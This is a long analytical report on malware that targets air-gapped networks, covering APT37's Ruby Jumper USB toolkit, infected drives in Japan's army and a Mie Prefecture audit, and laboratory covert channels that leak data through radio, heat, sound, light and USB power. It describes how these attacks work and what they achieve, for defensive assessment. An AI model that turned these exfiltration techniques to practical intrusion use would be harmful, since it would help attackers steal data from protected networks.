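The main account of Ruby Jumper is Zscaler's *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026), which attributes the campaign to APT37, a group backed by North Korea that ESET and others call ScarCruft. The attackers used six tools, five of them previously undocumented, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea's APT37 Expands Toolkit to Breach Air-Gapped Networks*.

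An infection starts when someone opens a malicious Windows shortcut. The shortcut displays a decoy document while installing the first tool, which downloads others from an account on Zoho WorkDrive, an ordinary cloud storage service. The next tool installs the programming language Ruby, disguised as a utility for USB drives, and Windows then starts it every five minutes. Two more tools run inside Ruby. THUMBSBD relays commands and data across the gap, and VIRUSTASK spreads the infection to new computers.

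THUMBSBD creates a hidden folder, made to look like the Windows recycle bin, on each USB drive. On the connected computer, it copies the attackers' commands into this folder. On the isolated computer, it carries out any commands addressed to that computer and saves the results in the folder to be carried back to the connected one. The commands can list folders, take files, run programs or change the malware's settings.

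The relay can also record the name of every file on a computer. GoldenDealer described a computer's programs and user accounts but not its files. With a full list, the attackers could request particular documents on the USB drive's next trip.

Each command carries an identifier calculated from details of the target computer's disk. The attackers presumably can't know the identifier until a USB drive has brought it back, so Ruby Jumper would need the same four journeys as the embassy toolkit and be just as slow.

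THUMBSBD also delivers FOOTWINE, a program that can record keystrokes, sound and video. FOOTWINE has to connect to the attackers' server before it accepts commands, so it is useful against the connected computer but could do nothing on an isolated one, as Park describes it.

VIRUSTASK handles the first crossing. It hides the user's files on a USB drive and replaces them with shortcuts of the same names. When the user opens a shortcut on another computer, it starts a copy of Ruby stored on the drive, so the computer needs neither its own copy nor an internet connection. If the computer isn't already infected, Ruby then runs another file that infects it. VIRUSTASK skips drives with less than two gigabytes free, presumably because it needs the space and a suddenly full drive would attract attention.

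Like GoldenJackal's toolkit, Ruby Jumper works only if the user opens something on the drive. Its trick is harder to avoid because VIRUSTASK replaces the user's individual files, whereas JackalWorm replaces a single folder. Anyone who brought the drive in to use one of those files would almost certainly click on its replacement.

The division of labour may also let the attackers control where the malware spreads. The file that would infect a new computer was blank when the attackers' tools first created it, so a drive prepared then would not have infected any computers. Park thinks the attackers fill it in later, either by hand or with a command. They could then examine the first computer and spread the malware only if its user seemed to work with an isolated network. Stuxnet was discovered because it spread without such control.

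The blank file also means that the published analysis lacks the code that would run first on an isolated computer, just as ESET's analysis lacks GoldenJackal's worm. Park calls the two tools together a complete air-gap attack toolkit, which fairly describes the design, but nobody has published the whole chain.

### Who Ruby Jumper was for

Park attributes the campaign to APT37 with high confidence. The attackers used BLUELIGHT, a backdoor already known from several of the group's campaigns, and a method of loading hidden code that Park regards as the group's signature. This evidence is much stronger than the clues about GoldenJackal because it involves whole tools and a distinctive technique. According to ESET's *APT Activity Report April 2026* (2026), the group later targeted an African country sometime between April and September 2026, probably to monitor either a scheme employing North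 Korean workers there or Russian activities.

Much less is known about Ruby Jumper's victims. Park names no government body or isolated network that the malware reached. The main clue is the decoy document, a North Korean newspaper article about the Palestinian-Israeli conflict, translated into Arabic. Park infers that the intended target was someone interested in North Korea's view of events. That could be a diplomat who carries files to a classified network, or a journalist or academic who has never used an isolated computer.

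Zscaler sells security products, and its report includes a section on how those products detect the campaign, so the company benefits if readers take the threat seriously. That is no reason to doubt its analysis of the code, which is detailed. But its conclusion that the two tools "bypass network isolation and infect air-gapped systems" is best read as a description of what the tools were built to do.

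## The infected USB drives in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force

GoldenJackal and Ruby Jumper needed skilled developers and patient operators, but in Japan a cheap USB drive that a soldier brought to work may have been enough to carry malware to an isolated network. For most of a year, staff at a regional headquarters of the Ground Self-Defense Force, Japan's army, used infected storage on computers, including some with no internet connection. The army found the malware in February 2025 but did not announce it. The business newspaper Nikkei revealed it on 25 June 2026 in an investigation based on leaked internal documents. On 15 September the army published its own findings, which were much less alarming.

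Both accounts date the discovery to February 2025, and Nikkei's explains how it happened. TechNews' *隨身碟藏中國病毒，日本自衛隊系統遭侵入一年未察覺* (2026) relates that someone at the Middle Army headquarters in Itami, near Osaka, noticed that a computer had become slow. Staff then examined a drive that had recently been plugged into it and found the malware, which the army's antivirus checks should have caught months earlier.

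### The two accounts

CyberInsider summarises Nikkei's investigation in English. *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明* (三村, 2026), an article on a Japanese security trade site, describes the army's findings in detail. A report in the regional newspaper 埼玉新聞, *感染ＵＳＢ、陸自隊員が持ち込み*, covers them more briefly.

| | Nikkei, June 2026 | The army, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of drives | Six of eight had the same malware | The Japanese wording fits one drive or several |
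| Origin | Internal records say they came from Ishikawa Prefecture in March 2024 | A soldier brought in the drive against the rules; investigators could not trace it further |
| Period of use | Nearly a year, until February 2025 | From April 2024; malware found in February 2025 |
| Virus checks | Security software skipped the drives, for unknown reasons | Staff did not do the required checks |
| Malware | Starts automatically; matches a strain used by a China-linked group | An old type that only copies itself |
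| Computers | More than 50 of about 480 had been connected to an infected drive, nearly half of them on isolated classified networks | No spread found |
| Stolen data | No theft reported | No leak found |

According to Nikkei, the drives were counterfeits made in China. They were advertised as holding one terabyte but held only about 240 gigabytes, on cheap microSD cards. The army has not confirmed who made them or linked China to the malware.

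### Where the accounts conflict

CyberInsider quotes the army in June as confirming malware on "a USB drive", while *Japan launches nationwide USB security review after military malware incident* (Nakanishi, 2026) says the army acknowledged infected "drives". The difference may come from translation, because Japanese nouns usually have no plural form.

Accounts differ more on where the drives came from. The Noto Peninsula earthquake hit Ishikawa prefecture in January 2024, and the headquarters was helping with the relief effort. The prefecture denied supplying the drives and said it had no record of buying or paying for them, according to *Japan to Launch Nationwide Audit After Malware-Infested USB Breach in China-Linked Case* (Seo, 2026). The army now says that a soldier brought the drives in and that the headquarters registered them as equipment during the relief effort.

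Both versions could be partly right. A soldier might have picked up some drives in Ishikawa, and a clerk might have recorded the prefecture as the supplier. Somewhat oddly, the army knows that the soldier was unaware of the infection but not where the soldier got the drive. Perhaps, more than a year later, nobody could remember where a cheap drive obtained during a disaster had come from. Registration made an unauthorised drive look like official equipment. The army now plans to record the source of every drive in its register.

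The accounts of the virus checks may also describe the same failure, since the checks did not happen if the security software was set to skip these drives. But a soldier forgetting to run a scan would be a single mistake, whereas an exclusion in the software could let through other drives too, and somebody may have set it up on purpose. The software's settings and logs should show which happened.

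The accounts are hardest to reconcile on whether the malware spread. *USB drives carrying China-linked malware infected Japanese military networks* (Cluley, 2026) describes the networks as infected in its title, but Nikkei's figure of more than 50 counts computers that had been connected to an infected drive. Malware on a drive can't infect a computer unless it runs there, so if the army's computers blocked programs from starting automatically, all of those counted could have stayed clean.

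Two details make the army's account harder to accept. First, six drives had the same malware. If all six were infected when they arrived, that fits the account. But if only one was infected and the malware copied itself to the other five at the headquarters, it must have run on at least one army computer. Second, the slow computer suggests that something was running on it, though a badly made counterfeit drive might slow a computer down by itself.

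The dates of the malicious files on the six drives could show whether the infection came before March 2024, if those dates are reliable. Logs from the 50 computers might show whether the malware ever ran. The army has not officially named the malware, but a sample, or just the name, would let outside analysts check what it could do.

The finding that nothing leaked depends heavily on the malware having been able only to copy itself. If that is correct, it could not have stolen anything, and the army would not need complete logs to rule out theft. If the army misidentified the malware, the finding is much weaker. South Korea's military said early on that its intranet was safe and had to withdraw the claim two months later. The Japanese army took 19 months to reach its published conclusion, which makes a similar mistake less likely, but outsiders still have to rely on its identification of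 the malware.

### A targeted attack or a stray virus

Nikkei's strongest evidence of a Chinese operation is the reported match with a strain that a US security company had documented in use by a China-linked group. The match is some evidence of where the malware came from, but little evidence of who put it on these drives. Malware that copies itself can keep spreading for years after its makers lose interest, as Agent.btz did. These drives could have picked it up from an infected computer at a factory, a seller's premises or someone's home.

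The way such drives are sold also suggests that the infection was an accident. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that similar counterfeits were still on sale online and had reached factories and research institutions across Japan. The source is not strong, and it does not establish that those drives had the same malware. But if they did, the army probably bought infected drives by chance, as many other customers did. An intelligence service could in principle infect a cheap product and wait for one to reach a military office, though it would have little control over who bought it.

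A targeted USB attack in Japan would be plausible. In the year to March 2025, the Japanese technology company Macnica (マクニカ) found a growing number of cases in which employees unknowingly ran malicious files from USB devices. In some cases, someone apparently connected with the attackers had been physically close to the victim. Macnica sells security products and was looking specifically for targeted attacks, so its findings do not show what share of all infected drives are involved in such attacks. Trend Micro's *USBを悪用したサイバー攻撃を解説* (2026) notes that investigators of serious incidents now seldom identify USB drives as the entry point.

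The infection at Itami was more likely a stray virus than espionage. A spy who got a drive into isolated command systems would presumably want it to collect information, and the army says this malware could not. This reasoning again depends on the army having identified the malware correctly, but nothing public contradicts that identification.

If the army is right, malware reached computers on isolated classified networks without any skilled attacker trying to put it there. It got in on a USB drive that had been used elsewhere, after somebody skipped a check, and it had no significant effect.

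### Mie Prefecture's audit

The incident also led to a rare count of infected drives in ordinary government use. On 26 June 2026, the day after Nikkei's report, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications sent local governments a confidential notice telling them to scan all their USB drives and to look for any that show more storage than they have.

Mie Prefecture, in central Japan, started checking its USB drives the same day. By 6 July it had checked 10,757 and found malware on 47, according to *三重県、庁内のUSBメモリ47個からマルウェア検知* (林, 2026). The audit covered every department except the Public Safety Commission, though checks on teachers' drives at 11 schools were unfinished. When staff found malware on a drive, they also checked the computers it had been used with and asked how people had used it.

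*三重県庁、私物USBメモリ全廃* (岡田, 2026) reports a final count in August of 12,357 drives, with no further infections. The 47 infected drives were therefore 0.38% of the total. On 29 of them, the malware was in old emails that staff had saved. The other 18 had picked it up from outside computers. Some of the malware was designed to steal information and some only to copy itself, but all of it was old and inactive, and Mie found no infected computers.

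Mie Prefecture had set up its computers so that malware could not run automatically, and it expected its antivirus software to stop any malware that a user ran by hand. An isolated network might be more vulnerable to the same 47 drives if its software and virus definitions were out of date.

Staff owned 3,789 of the drives themselves, nearly a third, and Mie has since banned personal drives. The ban should make it easier to keep track of what people use, but personal drives were no more likely to have malware than official ones. Fourteen personal drives (0.37%) had malware, compared with 0.39% of the 8,568 official drives.

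From July 2027, the national government plans to let local governments introduce only equipment with a low risk of cyberattack. Seo expects this rule to push out Chinese-made drives of the kind found in the army. It might keep out counterfeits, but it would not have prevented any of Mie's 47 detections, because all of them came from saved emails or outside computers. Mie blamed staff for not checking drives consistently when they used them, and the army found the same problem at Itami. The prefecture plans to automate these checks and set up separate computers for inspecting drives from outside.

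The true rate in Mie may have been somewhat higher than 0.38%. Between July and August the audit checked another 1,600 drives and found no malware on them, although at the July rate about seven would have been infected. The later drives may have been cleaner, or some staff may have wiped or thrown away suspect drives once they knew about the audit. A scanner also misses malware it doesn't recognise.

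Military drives may be infected less often than a prefecture's. The Japanese army checked its other units and reported no similar infections, whereas at Mie's rate, about 38 of every 10,000 drives would contain malware. However, the army may have counted only cases closely resembling the one at Itami. In September it still planned to look for other drives that units had acquired without following the proper procedure.

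### The risk from many drives

Even a low infection rate adds up when people carry many drives into a network. If a proportion *p* of drives have malware, the chance that any one drive is clean is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* drives are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one has malware is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At Mie's rate, *p* is 0.0038. The chance is about 32% for 100 drives and 85% for 500, and it passes 50% at 182. Old emails saved on a drive are less likely to infect a computer than a worm waiting to be run, so a second estimate counts only the 18 drives that picked up malware from outside computers. This lowers *p* to 0.0015, and the chance falls to about 14% for 100 drives and 52% for 500.

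The formula assumes that drives are infected independently of one another, which was far from true at Itami. If Mie's rate had applied independently to each of the eight drives there, the chance of exactly six being infected would have been less than one in ten trillion. The malware must have spread to the six from a common source or from one another.

When infections come in batches like this, the formula overstates the chance that a network receives any infected drives. Suppose an organisation has 500 drives in 50 batches of ten, and each batch is either entirely clean or entirely infected. At Mie's rate, the chance of at least one infected drive falls from 85% to about 17%, but an organisation that did receive infected drives would have at least ten instead of one or two. Mie's 47 infected drives were more scattered, across 37 departments.

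The calculation also assumes that each drive enters the network only once. A drive that goes back and forth can pick up an infection between entries, so the risk depends on where people take their drives as well as how many they have. Scanning each drive every time it enters or leaves the network reduces that risk.

These figures cover old malware that spreads by accident, and most of it would probably do little on an isolated network. They can't be used to estimate the chance of a targeted attack, which depends on whether somebody wants what is on the network and how hard they will work to get it. A skilled attacker would also try to avoid the scanners Mie relied on. If one of the prefecture's drives had been tampered with as carefully as TetrisPhantom's, the audit could easily have counted it among the 12,310 clean ones.

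## Laboratory research on covert channels across air gaps

Nearly all the malware described so far that could carry data across a true air gap used a USB drive. Since the 1990s, researchers have looked for ways to get data out without one, and have built covert channels that use a computer's radio emissions, heat, fan noise or blinking lights. In experiments, the fastest of these channels can leak an encryption key across a room in seconds. No attacker is publicly confirmed to have used one, with the possible exception of US spies, who reportedly hid radio hardware in computers.

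### A transmitter inside and a receiver nearby

In these experiments, malware on the isolated computer switches some part of it between two states, one standing for 1 and the other for 0. A nearby receiver detects the changes and turns them back into data. The malware usually sends a fixed pattern first to mark the start of the message, and may add bits for checking errors. In *LED-it-GO*, a study of hard-drive lights, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2017) added 24 bits for these purposes to every 256 bits of data, which made a transmission about 9% longer.

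The papers assume that somebody has already infected the isolated computer, so a covert channel solves only the later problem of getting data out.

The attacker also needs a receiver within range at the right time. In several experiments, the receiver is a phone or watch belonging to an employee who doesn't know it is infected. The attacker therefore has to infect two devices and rely on the employee to bring them together, much as GoldenJackal relied on someone to carry the drive.

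Most of these channels also work in only one direction. The malware can't detect whether anything is receiving, so it has to repeat its transmissions or time them by guesswork. It also has to find valuable files without new instructions, as did about half of the toolkits ESET examined.

### Radio

A changing electric current gives off radio waves, and software can control many of the currents in a computer. *AirHopper* (Guri, Kedma and colleagues, 2014) showed that malware could use the cable between a computer and its monitor as a radio transmitter. The malware generated patterns of black and white pixels that made the cable emit an FM signal, which a Samsung Galaxy S3 phone picked up with its built-in radio. This worked even with the monitor switched off, so the malware could wait to transmit until nobody was looking at the screen.

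AirHopper sent 13 to 60 bytes a second to a phone up to 7 metres away. An unshielded extension cable increased the range to 22 metres. The phone used its headphone cable as an aerial.

Ten years later, *RAMBO* (Guri, 2024) reported a similar result using a computer's memory. Intense bursts of writing to memory make the wiring between the memory and the processor emit radio waves, so a burst can stand for 1 and a pause for 0. The receiver was a software-defined radio (a general-purpose radio controlled by a computer) with an ordinary aerial. Guri tested three desktop computers running Linux. At 100 bits a second, the data arrived without errors from up to 7 metres away. At 1,000 bits a second, the range fell to 3 metres, where 2% to 4% of the bits were wrong.

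That error rate matters because a key with one wrong bit is useless. A 4,096-bit key sent once at that speed and distance would arrive with roughly 80 to 160 errors. The malware could compensate by sending the key repeatedly. If 3% of bits are wrong at random and the receiver takes a majority vote on each bit across nine copies, there is about a 99% chance of recovering the whole key correctly, but transmission takes 37 seconds instead of four.

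RAMBO also worked from inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a real one, but Guri warns that heavy activity elsewhere on the real computer might disrupt the signal. The tests do not show how well RAMBO would work on a busy server.

### Heat

Heat is far slower than radio, but it can carry commands into an isolated network as well as data out. *BitWhisper* (Guri, 2015) used two infected desktop computers placed side by side. One represented a machine on an isolated network, and the other a machine on a network with internet access. One computer ran its processor hard enough to warm the other, which detected the change with the temperature sensors that protect computers from overheating.

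This arrangement resembles real workplaces, where people who use an isolated network often have a separate computer for it next to their ordinary one. Guri typically saw such pairs 1 to 40 centimetres apart. The experiments took place in ordinary offices.

When the two computers were touching, the first took three minutes to warm the second by one degree and 26 minutes to warm it by four. At 30 to 35 centimetres, it could warm the second by at most one degree, and beyond 40 centimetres the second detected nothing. BitWhisper carried between one and eight bits an hour. Its speed also depended on the computers' surroundings. When they stood on a table in the middle of a room, away from any wall, one degree took about 25 minutes.

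In a demonstration, one computer used heat to tell another to aim and fire a toy rocket launcher. Such a short command could be very useful to a saboteur. Stuxnet's makers had no way to stop it once it was on a controller, and even eight bits an hour would be enough to send a code for "stop". But both computers would already have to be infected with malware containing the instructions for each command.

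### Sound

The simplest way to send data by sound is through a computer's speakers, at a pitch too high for people to hear. Secure sites often ban speakers for this reason. *Fansmitter* (Guri, Solewicz and colleagues, 2016) showed that malware could get round such a ban by varying the speed of the computer's cooling fans, which changed the pitch and loudness of their noise. A smartphone in the same room recorded the sound. This worked at up to 8 metres but carried only 900 bits an hour.

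People can hear fans, so the attackers would have to change the fan speed only slightly or transmit when the room was empty. Employees would probably take their phones with them when they left, so the attackers would then need another microphone in the room.

A smartwatch stays on its owner's wrist, and a guard might overlook one more easily than a phone. *SmartAttack* (Guri, 2025) tested a watch as the receiver for ultrasound from computer speakers. The watch received up to 50 bits a second at distances of more than 6 metres, though 5 bits a second was the most reliable speed. Reception depended on the angle of the watch, and the wearer's body could block the signal. Typing noise hardly interfered because most of it is much lower in pitch than the signal.

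SmartAttack's results need repeating before anyone relies on the exact figures. At 50 bits a second, the laptop's signal failed completely at 8 metres but arrived without errors at 9. The passive speakers, which need a separate amplifier, had the same error rates as the laptop at all nine distances, which would be a strange coincidence. The error rates also rise in steps of about one in 24, which suggests that each test used very few bits.

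### Light

Most desktop computers have a small light that flickers when the hard drive is busy. In LED-it-GO, malware controlled this light by timing its reads from the drive. A light sensor with a clear view of it received up to 4,000 bits a second from up to several metres away, the fastest rate among the channels described here. The light can blink up to 5,800 times a second, far too fast for people to see. Because it also flickers in normal use, a user would have little reason to be suspicious.

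Ordinary cameras are much slower receivers because they take relatively few pictures a second. A security camera, a webcam and a standard digital camera each received 15 bits a second, and a GoPro sports camera received 100 to 120. At night, Guri and colleagues could detect the signal from outside the building, 20 metres away, but they do not report a data rate for that distance.

Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL-ALT-LED*, did much the same with the Caps Lock, Num Lock and Scroll Lock lights on a keyboard. They reached 3,000 bits a second per light with a sensor and more than 120 with a smartphone. They calculated a theoretical range of more than 50 metres for an accurately aimed sensor. Keyboard lights rarely change in normal use, so a user is more likely to notice them blinking.

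### USB power

The newest of these channels dates from October 2026. In *SPECTER*, Choi, Jung and Yoon (2026) made a computer switch its USB devices on and off, or change their power settings, in a pattern that carried data. When someone plugged a phone into the computer to charge, the phone's charging status followed the pattern. An app on a Samsung phone could read that status, and the researchers read it from an iPhone by watching the charging symbol. The channel carried 0.2 to 0.25 bits a second.

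They also sent data with the light on a USB mouse, at one bit a second from a Windows laptop. None of the five kinds of device they tried worked this way on a Linux computer. They also detected the switching by radio, but only with the aerial touching the mouse's cable, and they give just two examples, of 6 and 48 bits.

SPECTER needs administrator rights on the isolated computer, and the user may notice that the phone repeatedly starts and stops charging or that the mouse has stopped working. Security software that checks only the data passing over the USB connection would miss the attack, because SPECTER hides nothing in that data. But if an organisation lets people charge phones from its most sensitive computers, attackers have simpler options than SPECTER.

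### What an attacker could send in the time available

The time needed to leak data is its size in bits divided by the channel's rate in bits per second. At 1,000 bits a second, a 4,096-bit encryption key takes about 4 seconds, and one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, takes about 250 years. At 50 bits a second, the key takes about 82 seconds and the terabyte about 5,000 years.

The table applies this calculation to the rates in the experiments. It leaves out repetition, error checks and time spent waiting for a receiver, so real transfers would take longer.

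| Channel | Receiver | Distance | Bits a second | 4,096-bit key | One terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirHopper (monitor cable) | Phone with FM radio | Up to 7 m | 104–480 | 9–39 seconds | 530–2,400 years |
| RAMBO (memory), fast | Software-defined radio | Up to 3 m | 1,000 | 4 seconds | 250 years |
| RAMBO (memory), slow | Software-defined radio | Up to 7 m | 100 | 41 seconds | 2,500 years |
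| BitWhisper (heat) | Neighbouring computer | Up to 40 cm | 1–8 an hour | 21–171 days | Over 100 million years |
| Fansmitter (fan noise) | Smartphone | Up to 8 m | 0.25 | 4.6 hours | 1 million years |
| SmartAttack (ultrasound) | Smartwatch | Over 6 m | 5–50 | 1.4–14 minutes | 5,000–51,000 years |
| LED-it-GO (drive light) | Light sensor | Up to several metres, in line of sight | 4,000 | 1 second | 63 years |
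| LED-it-GO (drive light) | Ordinary camera | Line of sight | 15 | 4.6 minutes | 17,000 years |
| CTRL-ALT-LED (keyboard light) | Light sensor | Line of sight | 3,000 | 1.4 seconds | 85 years |
| SPECTER (phone charging) | Phone | Plugged in | 0.2–0.25 | 4.6–5.7 hours | Over 1 million years |
| SPECTER (mouse light) | Observer or camera | Line of sight | 1 | 68 minutes | 250,000 years |

Passwords and encryption keys are the secrets most at risk because they are short, and a key can be as valuable as everything it protects if the attacker already has the encrypted files. The key to an offline cryptocurrency wallet is enough by itself to spend the money. Such a key may be only 256 bits long, but *BeatCoin* (2018), a study of leaking keys from these wallets, still describes heat as too slow to be of much use. Sending the key at BitWhisper's top speed would take 32 hours.

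RAMBO could also transmit keystrokes as they are typed, even at its slower speed. Guri allows 16 bits for each key pressed, so someone typing five characters a second produces 80 bits a second.

Documents take longer to transmit. RAMBO's example document is only 5 kilobytes, or a few pages of plain text. A more typical file of half a megabyte would take about 67 minutes at 1,000 bits a second. AirHopper needed 11 to 15 hours to send a file of that size at its most reliable setting, a delay that Guri and colleagues considered unacceptable for an attacker.

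Even at 1,000 bits a second, a patient attacker could steal more than passwords and keys. A hidden receiver permanently in range could collect nearly 4 gigabytes a year, enough for almost 8,000 half-megabyte documents. It would have to stay within 3 metres of the computer all year without anyone finding it, but spies have hidden microphones in offices for longer than that.

These channels are too slow to steal very large files. The 235 gigabytes reportedly stolen from South Korea's military in about eight weeks would have taken about 60 years to send at RAMBO's top speed. The weights of a large AI model can take up even more space, since a trillion weights at one byte each fill a terabyte.

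### One group's large share of the field

Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University in Israel wrote or co-wrote all the papers behind the table except SPECTER. His group also produced five of the eight earlier channels that Choi and colleagues list in their comparison. Of the other three, two take data from phones rather than isolated computers, and the third is earlier work by Choi.

A list of dozens of named attacks makes the field look broader than it is, because one group has often applied the same idea to another part of the computer. As a result, the reported speed of a channel usually comes from the group that invented it. Choi and colleagues, for instance, took the earlier rates from the original papers rather than measuring them again.

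The evidence for the basic physics comes from more than one laboratory. Markus Kuhn and Ross Anderson described hidden transmissions from video cables in 1998. In 2002 Joe Loughry and David Umphress proposed sending data with keyboard lights and reached 150 bits a second. *PowerHammer* (2018) describes two ultrasound experiments by other researchers. In 2013 Michael Hanspach linked laptops 19 metres apart at 20 bits a second, and Luke Deshotels sent data between smartphones up to 30 metres apart. Radio, light and sound can almost certainly carry data out of a computer, but it is less certain how fast they would do so outside a laboratory.

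### No confirmed use in a real attack

ESET found no actual or suspected case up to 2021 of malware using a covert physical channel to cross an air gap, and none seems to have become public since. Guri's 2024 paper lists many real programs that have targeted isolated networks, but none as an example of such a channel in use. SmartAttack in 2025 and SPECTER in October 2026 don't cite one either. Researchers in this field would have good reason to mention a real case, since it would show that their work matters. The toolkits that became public in those years, GoldenJackal's and Ruby Jumper, relied on USB drives.

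According to Guri and colleagues, security researchers claimed in 2013 to have found malware, known as BadBIOS, that passed data between air-gapped laptops by ultrasound. Nobody has publicly confirmed the claim, and ESET evidently did not count BadBIOS even as a suspected case.

The lack of known cases is weaker evidence that covert channels haven't been used than it would be for a connected toolkit, which leaves traces outside the isolated network. A covert channel might leave nothing there except a recording on the attacker's own equipment, so the public would probably not know if a spy service had used one successfully.

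A simpler explanation, though, is that an attacker who got in by USB drive could usually get data out the same way. A drive can carry gigabytes in one trip and needs no second device in the room, so a covert channel would have been slower, riskier and more work. Such a channel would make more sense against a site where drives may go in but never come out, or where the malware arrived inside new equipment.

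### Radio implants

The closest example to real use of these channels involves extra hardware. In December 2013 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published details from a leaked catalogue of spying equipment used by the US National Security Agency. SiliconANGLE's *The NSA uses good, old-fashioned radio waves to hack offline computers* (2014) quotes the catalogue's description of bugging devices that look like normal USB plugs and can send and receive data by radio. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA can spy on computers via radio, Snowden leaks show*, one of them, Cottonmouth I, could broadcast stolen information to a hidden relay station up to eight miles away.

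In January 2014, The New York Times' *N.S.A. Devises Radio Pathway Into Computers* reported that the agency had used such technology since at least 2008, which a catalogue of available tools could not show. Agents secretly put tiny circuit boards or USB cards into computers, and in some cases these sent data to a briefcase-sized relay station miles away. The article also reported that the agency had implanted software in nearly 100,000 computers around the world. That figure counts computers with implanted software, so it does not show how many contained a radio, or how many of those were on isolated government networks.

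These implants have purpose-built transmitters that reach miles, compared with metres for the laboratory channels. They also receive, so the attacker can send commands to the isolated computer. But somebody has to install the hardware, either at the factory or by secretly gaining access to the machine on site. That takes an intelligence service with agents or influence over a supplier, whereas RAMBO needs only malware and a radio nearby.

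The implants are therefore good evidence that a well-funded state was willing to go to great trouble to get a radio link to offline computers. They provide little evidence that states use the laboratory methods. If anything, they suggest that the NSA preferred dedicated transmitters to the weak signals an unmodified computer gives off.

### Shielding, distance and phone bans

Governments worried about stray signals long before anyone wrote malware to produce them. In 1985 the Dutch researcher Wim van Eck used a modified television set to reconstruct what was on a computer screen from its radio emissions. The American and NATO rules for protecting equipment against this kind of eavesdropping, known as TEMPEST, were highly classified throughout the Cold War, and the parts released since are heavily redacted.

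The rules limit how strong a revealing signal may be at a given distance. They sort equipment into zones by how large an area the owner must control around it to keep outsiders from picking up the signal. A computer that gives off strong signals needs a large controlled area or a shielded room, while a well-shielded one can stand closer to the fence. A related rule, red-black separation, keeps equipment that handles secrets physically apart from equipment that doesn't. These rules were meant for accidental leaks, but walls and distance weaken deliberate signals too.

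Distance works against most of the laboratory channels because their signals are weak. Keeping an ordinary office computer at least half a metre from the isolated one stops BitWhisper. Going by the ranges Guri measured, keeping receivers more than 10 metres away would stop RAMBO and Fansmitter, though a better aerial or microphone might reach further. Light is the exception, since a sensor with a good lens could in principle read a blinking light from across the street.

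Metal shielding blocks radio more reliably. Guri found that copper a millimetre thick effectively blocked RAMBO's signal, but considered such enclosures too expensive for wide use. Slowly changing magnetic fields can still pass through shielding, and Guri and colleagues describe two channels, ODINI and MAGNETO, that use them. Choi and colleagues put MAGNETO's maximum rate at 5 bits a second. PowerHammer sends data at up to 1,000 bits a second by varying the current a computer draws from the mains, so a shielded room would also need a filter on its power cable.

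The cheapest defences are against channels that use light and sound. Black tape over the drive light stops LED-it-GO, and removing the speakers prevents SmartAttack. Curtains or special window film block the view from outside, but not from a camera already in the room.

Banning phones, watches and other personal devices removes the most convenient receivers for several channels. It also stops people from photographing the screen, which is a much faster way to steal a document than any of the channels in these experiments. Guri concedes that such bans are hard to enforce and can interfere with work. A ban also doesn't remove a receiver hidden in the next room.

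Detecting a transmission is harder than blocking it. When Guri tried to detect RAMBO from unusual memory use, the monitoring slowed the computer and produced many false alarms, because hundreds of legitimate processes use memory constantly. SPECTER should be easier to detect, since few users have a reason to switch the same USB device on and off hundreds of times. Choi and colleagues suggest recording these events but have not tested this. Malware with administrator rights might also alter the records.

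### Whether to control USB drives first

An organisation that cannot afford both to shield its rooms and to control its USB drives has good reason to start with the drives, because all 17 attack toolkits in ESET's survey used them, according to SecurityWeek. Drive controls can also keep malware out, whereas shielding only helps once malware is inside.

The argument for shielding is that attackers adapt. If an organisation never lets a drive leave, an attacker who has got malware in through a supplier needs another way to get data out, and a covert channel becomes worth the trouble. There might be no known cases of attackers using one because USB drives have been easy to use, and that might change as drives become harder to use.

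This is a good reason to plan for covert channels, but not to put them ahead of USB drives. Tape, a phone ban and more space between computers cost little, and an organisation can introduce them while it brings USB drives under control. Expensive shielding makes most sense where the likely attacker is a state and a few short secrets protect a great deal, as in a room that holds master encryption keys.

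The NSA's implants are a stronger argument for shielding than any of the laboratory channels, because a state reportedly used them and a properly shielded room should block their radio signals too. But Cottonmouth I was disguised as a USB plug, so the first step is still to control what people connect to the computer. Because shielding is much harder to add to a finished building than to a new one, a government designing a site for an isolated network should decide early whether to include it, even if drives are the more urgent problem.

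## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The attacks on record used simpler means than the laboratory channels. The table compares the seven best-documented ones.

| Case | Isolation | Way in | Who carried it | Time to discovery | How it was found | Did data leave? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent.btz, US military, 2008 | Closed networks with guarded gateways | USB drive | Someone moving files, probably unaware | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Perhaps a little technical data | Clean-up lasting nearly 14 months |
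| Stuxnet, Natanz, 2007–2010 | Control systems with no internet link | Laptop, project file or USB drive | Contractors, staff or a recruited agent | One year for the 2009 version, about six for the 2007 one | It spread to computers elsewhere | Not needed for the sabotage | Probably about 1,000 broken centrifuges |
| South Korea's military, 2016 | Closed intranet, bridged by mistake | Antivirus server | Nobody; it came over the network | About two months | Undisclosed | Reportedly 235 gigabytes | Loss of war plans |
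| GoldenJackal, embassy and EU government body, 2019–2024 | Air-gapped machines, by ESET's account | USB drive, probably with a false folder | Staff, unaware | Unknown | ESET found the tools on other computers | Yes from connected computers, unproven for isolated ones | Espionage; crossing unproven |
| TetrisPhantom, Asia-Pacific government, 2023 | Air-gapped machines, by Kaspersky's account | Tampered secure USB drive | Staff, unaware | Unknown | Kaspersky's research | Amount unknown | Espionage |
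| Japan's army, 2024–2025 | Ordinary computers and closed classified networks | USB drive | A soldier, unaware | 10 to 11 months | A computer became slow | No, according to the army | None confirmed |
| Ruby Jumper, 2025 | No isolated victim identified | USB drive with false shortcuts | The user, unaware, by design | Unknown | Zscaler's research | Unknown | Crossing unproven |

Malware almost certainly reached the isolated side in the first three cases, and an infected drive reportedly reached it in Japan. In the other three, the crossing is inferred from what the tools could do and where researchers found them.

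### Who carried the malware and what got out

Most of the people who carried the malware in were staff doing their jobs. Natanz is the only case where reports describe someone bringing it in on purpose, and those reports depend on anonymous sources.

Attackers also tend to start somewhere less well guarded than the target. Stuxnet went through contractors, and the attackers in South Korea went through a security company. Trend Micro saw Tropic Trooper, an espionage group whose toolkit is called USBferry, move from a military hospital towards the military's physically isolated network. Trend Micro thinks the group chose such places because military sites may have stricter controls, such as checking USB drives on a quarantined machine first. The security of an isolated network therefore depends partly on the security of every organisation it exchanges drives with.

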